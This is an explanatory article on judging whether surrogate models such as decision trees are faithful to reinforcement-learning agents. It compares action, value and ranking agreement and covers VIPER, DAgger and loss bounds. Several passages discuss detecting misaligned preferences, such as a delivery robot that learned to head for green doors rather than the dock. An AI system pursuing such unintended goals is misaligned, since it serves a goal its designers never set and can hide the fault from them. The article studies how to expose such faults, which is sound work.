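# Matching Actions, Values or Rankings: How to Judge Whether a Surrogate Model Is Faithful to an Agent

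## Surrogate models and the three things they can copy

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to a complicated one so that people can read the simple model to learn something about the complicated one. In explainable reinforcement learning, the complicated model is an agent, a trained system that takes a sequence of actions, for example to play a video game or control a robot. The agent usually chooses its actions using a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to inspect. The surrogate might be a set of if-then rules, a short equation or a decision tree.

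A surrogate is useful only if it resembles the agent, which it can do in three ways. It can take the same actions, reproduce the agent's estimates of how well things will go, or rank the available actions in the same order. It can do well on one of these and badly on another, so anyone who calls a surrogate faithful needs to say in what respect. This is especially important when the surrogate is meant to reveal whether the agent has learned to pursue something its designers never intended.

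### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot is at a junction in a building, with a parcel for the loading dock. Its *state* is the information it can act on: its location, its battery level and whether it still has the parcel. Its three possible *actions* are to take the corridor, the courtyard or the stairs. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to score what just happened. In this example, a delivery earns 10, a fall on the stairs earns −5 and ends the run, and everything else earns 0.

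The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the third step is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, which is the standard definition used in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. The corridor always takes three steps, so its Q-value is 8.1. The courtyard takes two steps when the gate is open and six when it is locked. If the gate is open half the time, the courtyard's Q-value is the average of 9 and 5.9, about 7.45. The stairs always end in a fall, so their Q-value is −5.

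The *state value* is the expected return from the junction if the robot keeps acting as it does now. This robot always takes the corridor, so the state value equals the corridor's Q-value, 8.1. An action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the state value. Here it is 0 for the corridor, −0.65 for the courtyard and −13.1 for the stairs. The *action gap* is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. It is only 0.65 here, so the robot would lose little by going through the courtyard.

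A real agent has only estimates of these numbers, and some agents don't estimate all of them. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common designs. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Other agents learn both a policy, called the *actor*, which chooses actions, and a value function, called the *critic*, which estimates values during training. Many critics estimate only the state value, which by itself cannot rank the actions.

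### Distillation, and why so often into a tree

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) follow a typical procedure in *ReShap*. They ran agents trained on two Atari games and LunarLander (a simulated spacecraft landing) for 1,000 episodes per environment, and recorded every state an agent visited and the action it took there. For the Atari games, a neural network first reduced the screen images to 16 numbers. The researchers then fitted surrogates to the recorded pairs, with the agent's action as the label and nothing to indicate whether that action was good or bad.

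A decision tree puts a state through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. One of the trees in *ReShap*, distilled from an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, chooses action 7 for an example state because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can check each test but can't tell what feature 13 stands for, because it came out of the image-compressing network and has no name. In LunarLander, the features are speeds, angles and leg contacts, so people can understand the surrogates.

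The argument for using trees is older than most of this work. In the doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) pointed out that a tree gives an output for every possible input, whereas someone who extracts rules one at a time has trouble finding the inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree can also grow one test at a time, so its builder can track how closely it matches the original model and stop when it gets too big to read.

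Researchers have largely followed him, copying agents' actions and seldom their value estimates. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods for explaining agents work by mimicking and simplifying a complex model. In Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers, 34 build a surrogate of the agent's policy, and 17 of those use a decision tree. Nearly all the trees have actions in their leaves, while two approximate Q-values.

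### Actions, values, rankings

Suppose someone distils the robot into a tree that estimates 8 for the corridor, 2 for the stairs and 1 for the courtyard. Is the tree a good copy?

*Action agreement* is the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. At the junction, both choose the corridor, so that state counts as a full match. This measure shows how well the surrogate predicts what the agent will do.

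*Value error* is the average distance between the surrogate's estimates of what each option is worth and the agent's own estimates. The tree is off by 0.1 on the corridor, 7 on the stairs and 6.45 on the courtyard. The average is about 4.5, which is very large given that a delivery earns 10.

*Ranking agreement* is how closely the surrogate's ordering of the actions matches the agent's. The robot ranks the corridor first, then the courtyard, then the stairs. The tree also ranks the corridor first, but it puts the stairs above the courtyard. Kendall's τ, a common score for ranking agreement, runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and here it is one third. Ranking agreement is relevant to predicting what the agent would do if its first choice were unavailable. Without the corridor, the robot would choose the courtyard, while the tree would choose the stairs.

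In an early example from Craven's thesis, Q-values changed the meaning of an agreement score. Craven distilled a decision tree from a network that other researchers had trained to run the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decided whether each car should stop at the next floor or carry on. The tree had only four tests, though some combined several features, and it matched the network on 89.4 to 91.9 percent of states, depending on the traffic. Craven then plotted the network's Q-values and found that the mismatches clustered where stopping and carrying on were worth about the same. Where one action was clearly better, the tree nearly always agreed with the network. Its errors were therefore less serious than a 10 percent error rate suggests. Action agreement alone could not have shown this, because it counts every mismatch equally, regardless of the difference in value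 between the two actions.

### Fidelity against accuracy

The practice of scoring a copy by its *fidelity* comes from rule extraction, research on turning trained neural networks into readable rules that was most active in the 1990s and early 2000s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria that became the field's standard. Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network, usually measured as the percentage of test cases that both classify the same way. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases that the rules classify correctly. Consistency is whether rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test cases alike. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

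Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that the first two of these criteria, fidelity and accuracy, conflict, although researchers had tried to maximise all four together. His proof requires only one test case that the network gets wrong. On that case, rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and fidelity if they give the right one, so no set of rules can reach 100 percent on both. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly. Rules that copy it perfectly have 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy, while rules that copy it but correct its ten errors have 90 percent fidelity and 100 percent accuracy.

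Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on the cases the network gets wrong. Crude rules can still improve both by correcting their mistakes on the ninety cases it gets right, and the conflict matters little for a classifier that is nearly always right. But one of Zhou's own algorithms gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy under one configuration and the reverse under another, and he had no principled way to say which was better.

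Zhou's answer was that it depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants an accurate system that people can read is doing rule extraction *using* neural networks. The network is then only a tool, and the rules don't need to be faithful to it. Someone who wants to know how a given network works is doing rule extraction *for* neural networks, where fidelity matters and accuracy does not. Zhou even considered rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable in the second case, because they cannot show how the network works. He took the first goal to be the main one and called understanding the network secondary, but for anyone worried about what a trained system has learned, understanding the network is the main goal.

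### Replacing an agent or explaining it

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extended the argument to agents, where it becomes more complicated. An agent has no list of correct actions comparable to a classifier's correct labels, so average return over whole runs has to stand in for accuracy. But two policies can earn the same return through entirely different behaviour. Small differences also accumulate, because one unusual action leads to an unusual state where the surrogate may have had no training data, and its behaviour then diverges further from the agent's.

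Because of that drift, a surrogate's fidelity score will generally depend on whether we measure it on the states the agent visits, the states the surrogate visits when it is in control, or states chosen because they bear on some question about the agent. Bewley treats the agent's states as the obvious default for explaining an agent and allows the other two where the question calls for them.

Bewley mainly argues that replacing an agent and explaining it are separate projects. A readable policy meant to replace the agent should earn high return, and it need not resemble the old policy. If the agent will stay in use and the aim is to understand it, the surrogate should be faithful to it and serve only as a "scientific instrument", never choosing actions in the agent's place. A surrogate built for explanation that outperforms its agent, as in Zhou's case, is therefore a problem, because it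 leaves out whatever the agent does badly. Bewley also notes that a surrogate used for explanation could model the agent's value function instead of predicting its actions.

He had examples in which matching the original policy closely did not lead to the best performance, including one from his own earlier work on simulated driving. In that work, medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, even though the largest trees matched the original driving policies on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test states.

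Six years on, the aims still get mixed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives as its primary goal that a tree should replace a pole-balancing network without loss of control quality, which is a fine goal, but a different one from explaining the network. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found one surrogate that agreed with its agent 82.9 percent of the time and played poorly, and another that agreed only 54.7 percent of the time and outscored its agent. The LunarLander results in *ReShap* are starker still. These are two surrogates of the same DQN agent:

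| Surrogate | Action agreement | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That is right for replacing the agent, but the logistic regression does a poor job of explaining why this agent lands so badly, because the regression lands about twice as well by the game's own scoring.

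Bewley's separation is perhaps a little too strict. If a surrogate has high agreement but a very poor return, it has probably gone wrong in states that matter, or its small errors have compounded, and either is worth knowing. A good return, however, is almost no evidence that the surrogate resembles the agent. A policy that beats the agent can still help expose a fault in the agent if someone compares the two. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from agents with continuous actions, includes such a test. It applies the extracted rules to related situations, such as mirror images, and lets them override the agent there. If the return goes up, the agent had a weakness in those situations.

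### What catching misaligned preferences would require

An agent has *misaligned preferences* when it orders outcomes differently from the way its designers intended. Suppose the loading dock in the robot's training building had a green door, and the robot learned to head for green doors. As long as the dock is behind the green door, the robot delivers every parcel and its behaviour doesn't reveal the fault. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun developed a roughly similar fault.

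To reveal the robot's fault, a surrogate has to copy it, which rules out choosing the surrogate by its return. The surrogate also has to match the robot in states where the dock and the green door are in different places. Those states may be rare or missing in a record of the robot's ordinary runs, in which case even perfect agreement on that record doesn't show that the surrogate has copied the fault. *ReShap* reports an extreme case in which one Ms. Pac-Man agent took a single action throughout. Every surrogate matched it trivially, so the researchers set the result aside as uninformative. For the robot, the states worth testing are those with the door moved, which Bewley would pick to suit the question.

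The surrogate's features matter as much as its score. A tree that tests the colour of doors can show a reader what the robot is pursuing. If the tree tests map coordinates instead, it may predict the same routes through the training building, but its reader will conclude that the robot goes to the dock.

Finally, someone has to compare the agent's ordering with the intended one, so the surrogate must show enough of that ordering. Copied actions show only the top choice in each state and leave the rest to inference. Copied rankings or Q-values show more, but only if the numbers behind them are related to how the agent acts. In a DQN they are, because the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In an actor-critic agent, the actor can choose actions without the critic after training, so a surrogate of the critic may faithfully copy something that no longer affects what the robot does.

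## What one kind of match guarantees about the others

If an agent acts on its Q-values, as a DQN does, a surrogate that matches those Q-values exactly also matches the agent's ranking of actions and its choice. The ranking comes from sorting the actions by Q-value, and any surrogate with the same ranking makes the same choice because it has the same action at the top. The only exception is a tie for first place, where the agent and surrogate could choose differently unless they break ties by the same rule.

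These guarantees don't hold in reverse. An agent's preferred action doesn't determine its full ranking. In the Atari game Seaquest, which has 18 actions, the other 17 could be ranked in about 356 trillion orders. The full ranking doesn't determine the Q-values either, because doubling them all or adding 100 to each leaves the ranking unchanged. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents update rules that widen the differences between Q-values while keeping the best policy optimal, so two agents can act identically and still have different Q-values.

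In practice, a surrogate rarely matches the agent's Q-values exactly. A tree with eight leaves can hold at most eight sets of Q-values, while the agent may have a different set in every state. An exact match would guarantee the same actions, but a surrogate with nearly perfect Q-values can still choose the wrong action.

### Three surrogates in one state

Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, and the agent's Q-values for them are 10.0, 9.8 and 2.0. The table shows how three surrogates score on that state.

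| Surrogate | Its Q-values for A, B, C | Its choice | Action agreement | Kendall's τ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 9.7, 9.9, 2.1 | B | 0 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Lopsided | 50, 3, 4 | A | 1 | 1/3 | 16.27 |
| Shrunken | 3, 2, 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 5.27 |

The value error for this state is the mean absolute error, which for the close surrogate is the average of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of actions that the surrogate puts in the agent's order minus the number it reverses, all divided by the total number of pairs. The close surrogate reverses A and B but has the other two pairs right, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3.

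The close surrogate has by far the smallest error, but it is the only one that chooses the wrong action. It slightly underestimates A and overestimates B, which is enough to reverse their order because A was only 0.2 ahead. The lopsided surrogate chooses the right action even though its value for that action is off by 40.

The close and lopsided surrogates have the same τ, but their mistakes are very different. The close one swaps two actions that the agent values almost equally, while the lopsided one swaps B and C, whose values differ by 7.8. If action A were unavailable, the close surrogate would correctly predict B, and the lopsided one would wrongly predict C.

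If the close surrogate acted in the agent's place, its mistake would reduce the expected value of 10 by only 0.2, but it still predicts the agent's next move incorrectly.

### How small the errors must be

There is a simple condition under which an approximate copy keeps the agent's choice. Let $a^*$ be the agent's best action in a state and $g$ the action gap there. Suppose the surrogate's estimate $\hat Q$ is off by less than $g/2$ for every action. Then for any other action $a$,

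$$\hat Q(s,a^*) > Q(s,a^*) - \tfrac{g}{2} \ge Q(s,a) + \tfrac{g}{2} > \hat Q(s,a).$$

A surrogate keeps the agent's best action if every error in its values is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, because a drop in one and a rise in the other can't add up to the whole gap. In the example, the gap is 0.2, so every error would have to be below 0.1, but the close surrogate is off by 0.3 on action A. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that if the largest error anywhere in a problem is below half the smallest action gap in any state, the estimates lead to the best action in every state. By the same reasoning, the whole ranking in a state stays the same if the errors are below half the smallest difference between any two actions' values.

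This condition is hard to apply to the value error that researchers would normally report, because it limits the largest error, while value error is an average that can be low even when a few states have large errors. The condition also depends on the gap, so an average error of 0.17 is small compared with Q-values of about 10 but guarantees nothing when the gap is 0.2. Agents that act many times a second may have tiny gaps in most states, because a single action rarely changes much.

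The condition is not necessary either. The shrunken surrogate breaks it on all three actions and still ranks them perfectly. An error that is the same for every action cancels out, so only errors in the differences between Q-values affect the choice. Value error penalises both kinds of error equally.

The action gap also limits the damage when an error changes the surrogate's choice. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which mistakes become less likely but more harmful as the gap grows. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the action the surrogate prefers has a true Q-value within 2ε of the best. Errors therefore matter most in states where the gap is of intermediate size. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reaches the same conclusion about random errors in Q-values, which do real harm only where the gap is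 about as large as the errors and neither is small.

Continuous actions such as steering angles need a different condition, because another angle is always almost as good as the best one, which leaves no gap. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses how quickly the Q-value falls as the action moves away from the best one. A faster fall limits the loss from errors, much as a wide gap does. Suppose the Q-value falls with the square of the distance, and the error in Q-value differences grows at most in proportion to the distance. Then halving the error cuts the possible loss to a quarter.

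### What acting on approximate values can cost

Those limits apply to a single choice, and an agent makes many. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit for the whole run, tightening an earlier result by Bertsekas. If estimates are within ε of the optimal Q-values in every state and for every action, then someone who always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most

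$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

in return, compared with acting optimally.

To prove the bound, let $L$ be the largest loss from any starting state. The first choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$, for the reason just given, and the loss from the next state onward is at most $L$, which one step of discounting reduces to $\gamma L$. So $L \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to $L \le 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Each step can lose up to $2\varepsilon$, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights over all steps.

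With errors of up to 0.3, as in the close surrogate, the bound is 6 when γ is 0.9 and 60 when γ is 0.99. A bound of 60 is useless when the agent's expected return is only 10. The bound does show that very small errors cannot cause a large loss, which was the worry Singh and Yee set out to address.

The theorem is about optimal Q-values, and the agent under study may be far from optimal, but a similar limit holds relative to the agent itself. If the surrogate's estimates are within ε of the true Q-values of the agent's policy, choosing the action with the highest estimate at every step earns at most 2ε/(1−γ) less than the agent earns. It can also earn much more, because choosing actions this way may improve on the agent's policy. So even a near-perfect copy of an agent's true Q-values can behave differently from the agent, if the agent doesn't act on those values.

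Singh and Yee also warn that a surrogate can have a small loss and still behave badly. Suppose the delivery robot starts so far from the loading dock that it arrives on the fiftieth step. With γ at 0.9, that delivery is worth about 0.06 at the start, so a surrogate that never delivers anything loses only 0.06. Any measure that weights mistakes by Q-values has this problem, because Q-values depend on the rewards and the discount.

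What about a surrogate that matches actions instead? Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that if it disagrees with the agent on a share δ of the states the agent visits, it loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single step. The square makes this much worse than Singh and Yee's bound. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the steps, and the other appears because a single wrong action could, in the worst case, ruin everything that follows.

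Garrido-Merchán tested the bound on a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents were actor-critic networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the surrogates were lists of logical rules. The world has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could calculate every return exactly. For the fully trained agents, the surrogates disagreed with the agents on about 5 percent of visited states. The bound allowed a loss of about 990, far more than the best possible return of 0.81.

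He then replaced the worst case with the actual cost of each disagreement, using a result by Kakade and Langford called the performance-difference lemma. In this setting, it says that

$$J_{\text{agent}} - J_{\text{surrogate}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, A(s, a_{\text{agent}}).$$

$J$ is the expected return, $D$ is the set of states where the agent and the surrogate disagree, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and $A$ is the advantage of the agent's action when the surrogate chooses every later action. States where they agree contribute nothing. A bound based on these advantages was typically about 13,700 times tighter and came to 0.0727, equal to the actual difference in return.

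So we can infer little about return from action agreement unless we also know how the disagreements affect return. In this experiment, wherever a surrogate chose a different action from its fully trained agent, its action was at least as good, so the rules outperformed the agent they copied. This helps if the surrogate will replace the agent, but for the reasons Zhou and Bewley gave, it is a drawback when the surrogate is meant to explain the agent's behaviour.

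### DAgger and VIPER

If the mistakes that lose the most reward are the ones that matter, it makes sense to train the surrogate to avoid those first. The best-known method for this is VIPER, which *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced as an extension of an older method, DAgger.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is meant to limit the drift that a surrogate's small errors cause. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the learner first trains on states and actions recorded from an expert, which here is the agent. The learner then acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reaches. These examples are added to the dataset, the learner trains again on all the data, and the process repeats.

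DAgger counts every mistake equally. Bastani and colleagues instead measured a surrogate policy π in a state $s$ by the loss

$$\ell(s,\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the agent's values. This is how much return disappears if the surrogate takes one action and the agent then takes over. At the example state, choosing B costs 0.2 and choosing C costs 8.

Their Lemma 2.1 shows that, in a task of $T$ steps without discounting, $T$ times the average loss over the states the surrogate visits equals the agent's expected return minus the surrogate's. This holds because, if the surrogate controls the first few steps of a run and then hands over to the agent, letting it control one more step before the handover changes the expected return by exactly the loss at that step. Adding up these changes over all $T$ steps gives the difference in expected return between a run the agent controls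 throughout and one the surrogate controls throughout. This is the performance-difference lemma again, but with the agent's values and the surrogate's states, whereas Garrido-Merchán used the surrogate's values and the agent's states.

The usual tree-building algorithms can't minimise this loss directly, because they expect each example to have one right answer and one weight. VIPER therefore charges every mistake in a state as if it were the worst one available. The weight of a state is

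$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The agent plays a batch of runs, and VIPER records every state and the agent's action in it.
2. VIPER draws a new training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights.
3. A standard algorithm called CART fits a decision tree to that training set.
4. The tree plays the next batch of runs, the agent labels the states the tree reached, and these join the earlier records.
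5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

Bastani and colleagues gave an example, in their Theorem 2.3, where counting disagreements picks the worse policy. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. A large prize lies off a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. With one choice of numbers, the large prize is worth 30 and the small one 29.5. The agent walks left, takes the exit and collects 30. Now compare two very simple surrogates:

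| Surrogate | Disagreements with the agent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 of 10 states | 0 |
| Always go right | 9 of 10 states | 29.5 |

The surrogate that always goes left agrees with the agent on 90 percent of actions, but its one mistake is walking past the exit, so it gets no reward. The other surrogate chooses the wrong action almost everywhere and loses only 0.5.

The example is decisive in favor of weighting by value when the goal is to choose a replacement for the agent, but it is closer to an argument against doing so when the goal is to explain the agent. The agent heads for the prize on the left, while the surrogate with the better value-weighted score heads for a different prize in the opposite direction. Someone who studied that surrogate would be wrong about what the agent pursues, while someone who studied the other surrogate would at least know which way the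 agent goes.

### How well VIPER works

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on the Atari game Pong, replacing the screen image with seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle. Their agent was a DQN that achieved a perfect score of 21. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
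| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are roughly four to twenty-seven times smaller, probably because it uses its nodes on states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. The smaller trees were also much quicker to check with automated tools, which was the purpose of the work. But a tree with 769 nodes is still too large for a person to read, and because the compared trees have equal return, the comparison doesn't show which method copies the agent more faithfully.

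Bastani and colleagues proved that weighting by value can make the worst-case loss grow in proportion to the length of a run instead of its square, as long as the surrogate is accurate in critical states. The proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so VIPER uses a heuristic for them instead.

Later comparisons also measure return. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies from existing agents. DAgger did better than copying recorded actions, and VIPER's weighting did best on the Atari games, though only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. The weighting couldn't be used with many of the agents, because PPO agents don't calculate Q-values and the weighting doesn't work with continuous actions.

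Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, asked how far VIPER's trees are from the best possible ones. They limited trees to three levels of tests and used an optimisation program to search directly for the tree with the highest return. Given two hours, the direct search matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small problems. One of the largest differences was on a 12-by-12 frozen lake with holes in the ice, where VIPER scored 0.19 and the direct search scored 0.68, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

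Vos and Verwer traced the poor result to wasted leaves. The optimal agent often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER's tree uses leaves on that side. But the small tree can't imitate the whole route and never reaches that side. The direct search uses leaves only for places its own tree will visit.

Those leaves are wasted if the tree will replace the agent. But a reader who wants the tree to explain the agent needs them, because they describe what the agent does in places it often visits. The tree with the higher score omits this information, and the direct search did not use the agent at all.

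### Whose values set the weights

VIPER's weights depend on the worst action in a state, even when no one would confuse it with the best. At the delivery robot's junction, the stairs raise the weight to 8.1 − (−5) = 13.1. The corridor and the courtyard differ in value by only 0.65, but a tree that confuses them gets the same training penalty as one that sends the robot down the stairs. With only two actions, the problem disappears because the weight is then the action gap. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends this weighting to groups of agents, using the difference in value between the team's best and worst joint actions.

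A more serious problem is that the weights come from the agent's Q-values, so a state that matters to people can get no weight. Suppose the robot has two equally short routes to the dock, and one crosses newly laid concrete. The robot's rewards don't depend on whether it crosses the concrete, so both routes have a Q-value of 8.1 and the state where it chooses between them has a weight of zero. VIPER will never include that state in a training set. The robot may ruin the floor every time while the tree chooses the other route, and the tree's *value-weighted agreement*, which weights each mistake by the resulting loss in Q-value, will still be perfect.

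Weights calculated from the designers' rewards instead can be close to zero in states where the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. One example is the robot that learned to head for green doors, in a building where the dock is somewhere else. Its actual return is zero whichever step it takes next, because it will go to the green door afterwards and never deliver the parcel. If nothing nearby carries a penalty, the true Q-values under the designers' rewards give every state on that route a weight at or near zero. The robot's own *estimates* may still give the green door a high value, carried over from training, and weights based on those estimates would make the tree copy the turn towards the door.

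The agent's own value estimates are the better weights for identifying its goals, but they don't account for the damage it does along the way. Plain action agreement avoids this problem if someone tests the states where the damage occurs. It seems sensible to report both measures and say where the Q-values came from.

### Trees trained on their own states

Bewley also objected that after the first round, VIPER trains the tree on states the tree reaches, which may not be the states the agent reaches. He argued that Bastani and colleagues then used the tree to establish properties of the agent, which is questionable if the tree learned from different states.

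The mixture can be very uneven. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 runs each, and the agent was in control only in the first round, so it supplied 10 of the 800 runs. This does no harm if the tree soon plays like the agent, since both then visit much the same states. But if a small tree plays differently, most of the training data could come from states the agent never visits.

The objection seems partly unfair to that paper. Bastani and colleagues mostly present their results as facts about the trees, which they hoped people would use in place of the networks. In *MAVIPER*, a version for several agents, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state explicitly that they judge trees by performance because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the original networks.

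But one result in the VIPER paper supports Bewley's worry. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node decision tree and the network it was extracted from both got perfect scores in testing. An automated check then showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The network didn't have this flaw, but anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had it too.

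Other researchers do use such trees as explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a tree using DAgger, with states from both the agent and the tree, then extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree. Training on the extra states isn't a mistake, since the agent labels them all and some may be informative. But researchers should measure agreement separately on states the agent visits, and check any surprising behaviour in the tree against the agent before attributing it to the agent.

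### When action probabilities carry value information

PPO agents don't calculate Q-values, but they give a probability for every action. For agents without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues set $Q(s,a)$ to the logarithm of the probability of $a$, which is close to exact under one condition.

The condition is that training rewarded the agent for randomness as well as return. An *entropy-regularised* agent maximises return plus a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. A number α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. In a single state, the agent chooses probabilities π to maximise

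$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives $\log \pi(a) = Q(a)/\alpha$ minus a constant that is the same for every action. This is the softmax formula, in which probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. The constant cancels when we compare two actions:

$$\log \pi(a) - \log \pi(b) = \frac{Q(a) - Q(b)}{\alpha}.$$

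The probabilities therefore determine every difference between Q-values in a state, up to the scale α. They determine the ranking even when α is unknown. VIPER's weights are also differences between Q-values, and only their proportions matter, so a constant temperature doesn't affect the weighting either. These Q-values include the entropy bonuses the agent expects later as well as return. Researchers can use the same formula, with a temperature they choose, to turn a DQN's Q-values into softened training targets.

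For the state with Q-values of 10.0, 9.8 and 2.0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 55 percent, 45 percent and 0.02 percent. The first two show that A and B are nearly equal, which the choice of A alone would not show. But the probabilities give the least usable information about the actions with the lowest values. To preserve the value of C, a surrogate has to match its tiny probability very precisely. With an error of one percentage point, C's apparent Q-value could be anything up to about 6. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of C is around 10⁻³⁵, which is too small for any surrogate to learn from.

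Many agents don't meet the condition. PPO often runs with a small entropy bonus or none, and without the bonus, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the best action. Any probability left on the other actions then depends partly on when training stopped. Garrido-Merchán points out that the most probable action may not have the highest Q-value.

His results show that this happens. He stopped training 15 agents early and compared them with the same set of improved rule lists. The agents fell short by 0.10 on average when they sampled from their probabilities, and by 0.57 when they always took the most probable action. If that action had always had the highest Q-value, taking it every time couldn't have lowered the return. So in at least some states, the most probable action didn't have the highest Q-value, and a surrogate that copied the probabilities perfectly would misrepresent the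 agent's values.

Even ideal action probabilities don't show how good a state is overall. Adding 100 to all three Q-values leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a surrogate can match every probability in two states without showing which state the agent prefers.

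## What actions, rankings and values reveal about preferences

A surrogate can't reveal more about an agent's preferences than the actions, action rankings or Q-values it copies. Suppose it copies one of these perfectly in every state. How much could an observer then infer about the agent's reward? The agent's reward here means the goal its choices serve, which may differ from the reward its designers used in training. For the robot that learned to head for green doors, that goal is reaching them.

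### Many rewards for one set of actions

Researchers call the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and the set is large. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ hold the same probabilities under the agent's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

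$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, so the condition means that in every state, the agent's action leads to next states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the agent's policy beats worse ones by the largest margin. This gives a single answer, but the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with the other rewards in the set. The method also tends to select rewards with large action gaps, so those gaps aren't evidence that the agent cares strongly about its choices.

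Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished harmless ambiguity about an agent's rewards from ambiguity that more observation can resolve. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, is harmless because it changes no decision in any environment. Other ambiguities arise only because the agent never faced a choice that would reveal which rewards it has, and observing it in a new environment can remove them.

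In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because the agent also gets a smaller reward at square y, which it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and gives some idea of how much.

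Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer saw the agent's whole policy in a single maze, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5 on average, even with the best combination of maze and settings. They did better by showing the agent a series of mazes, choosing each to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible.

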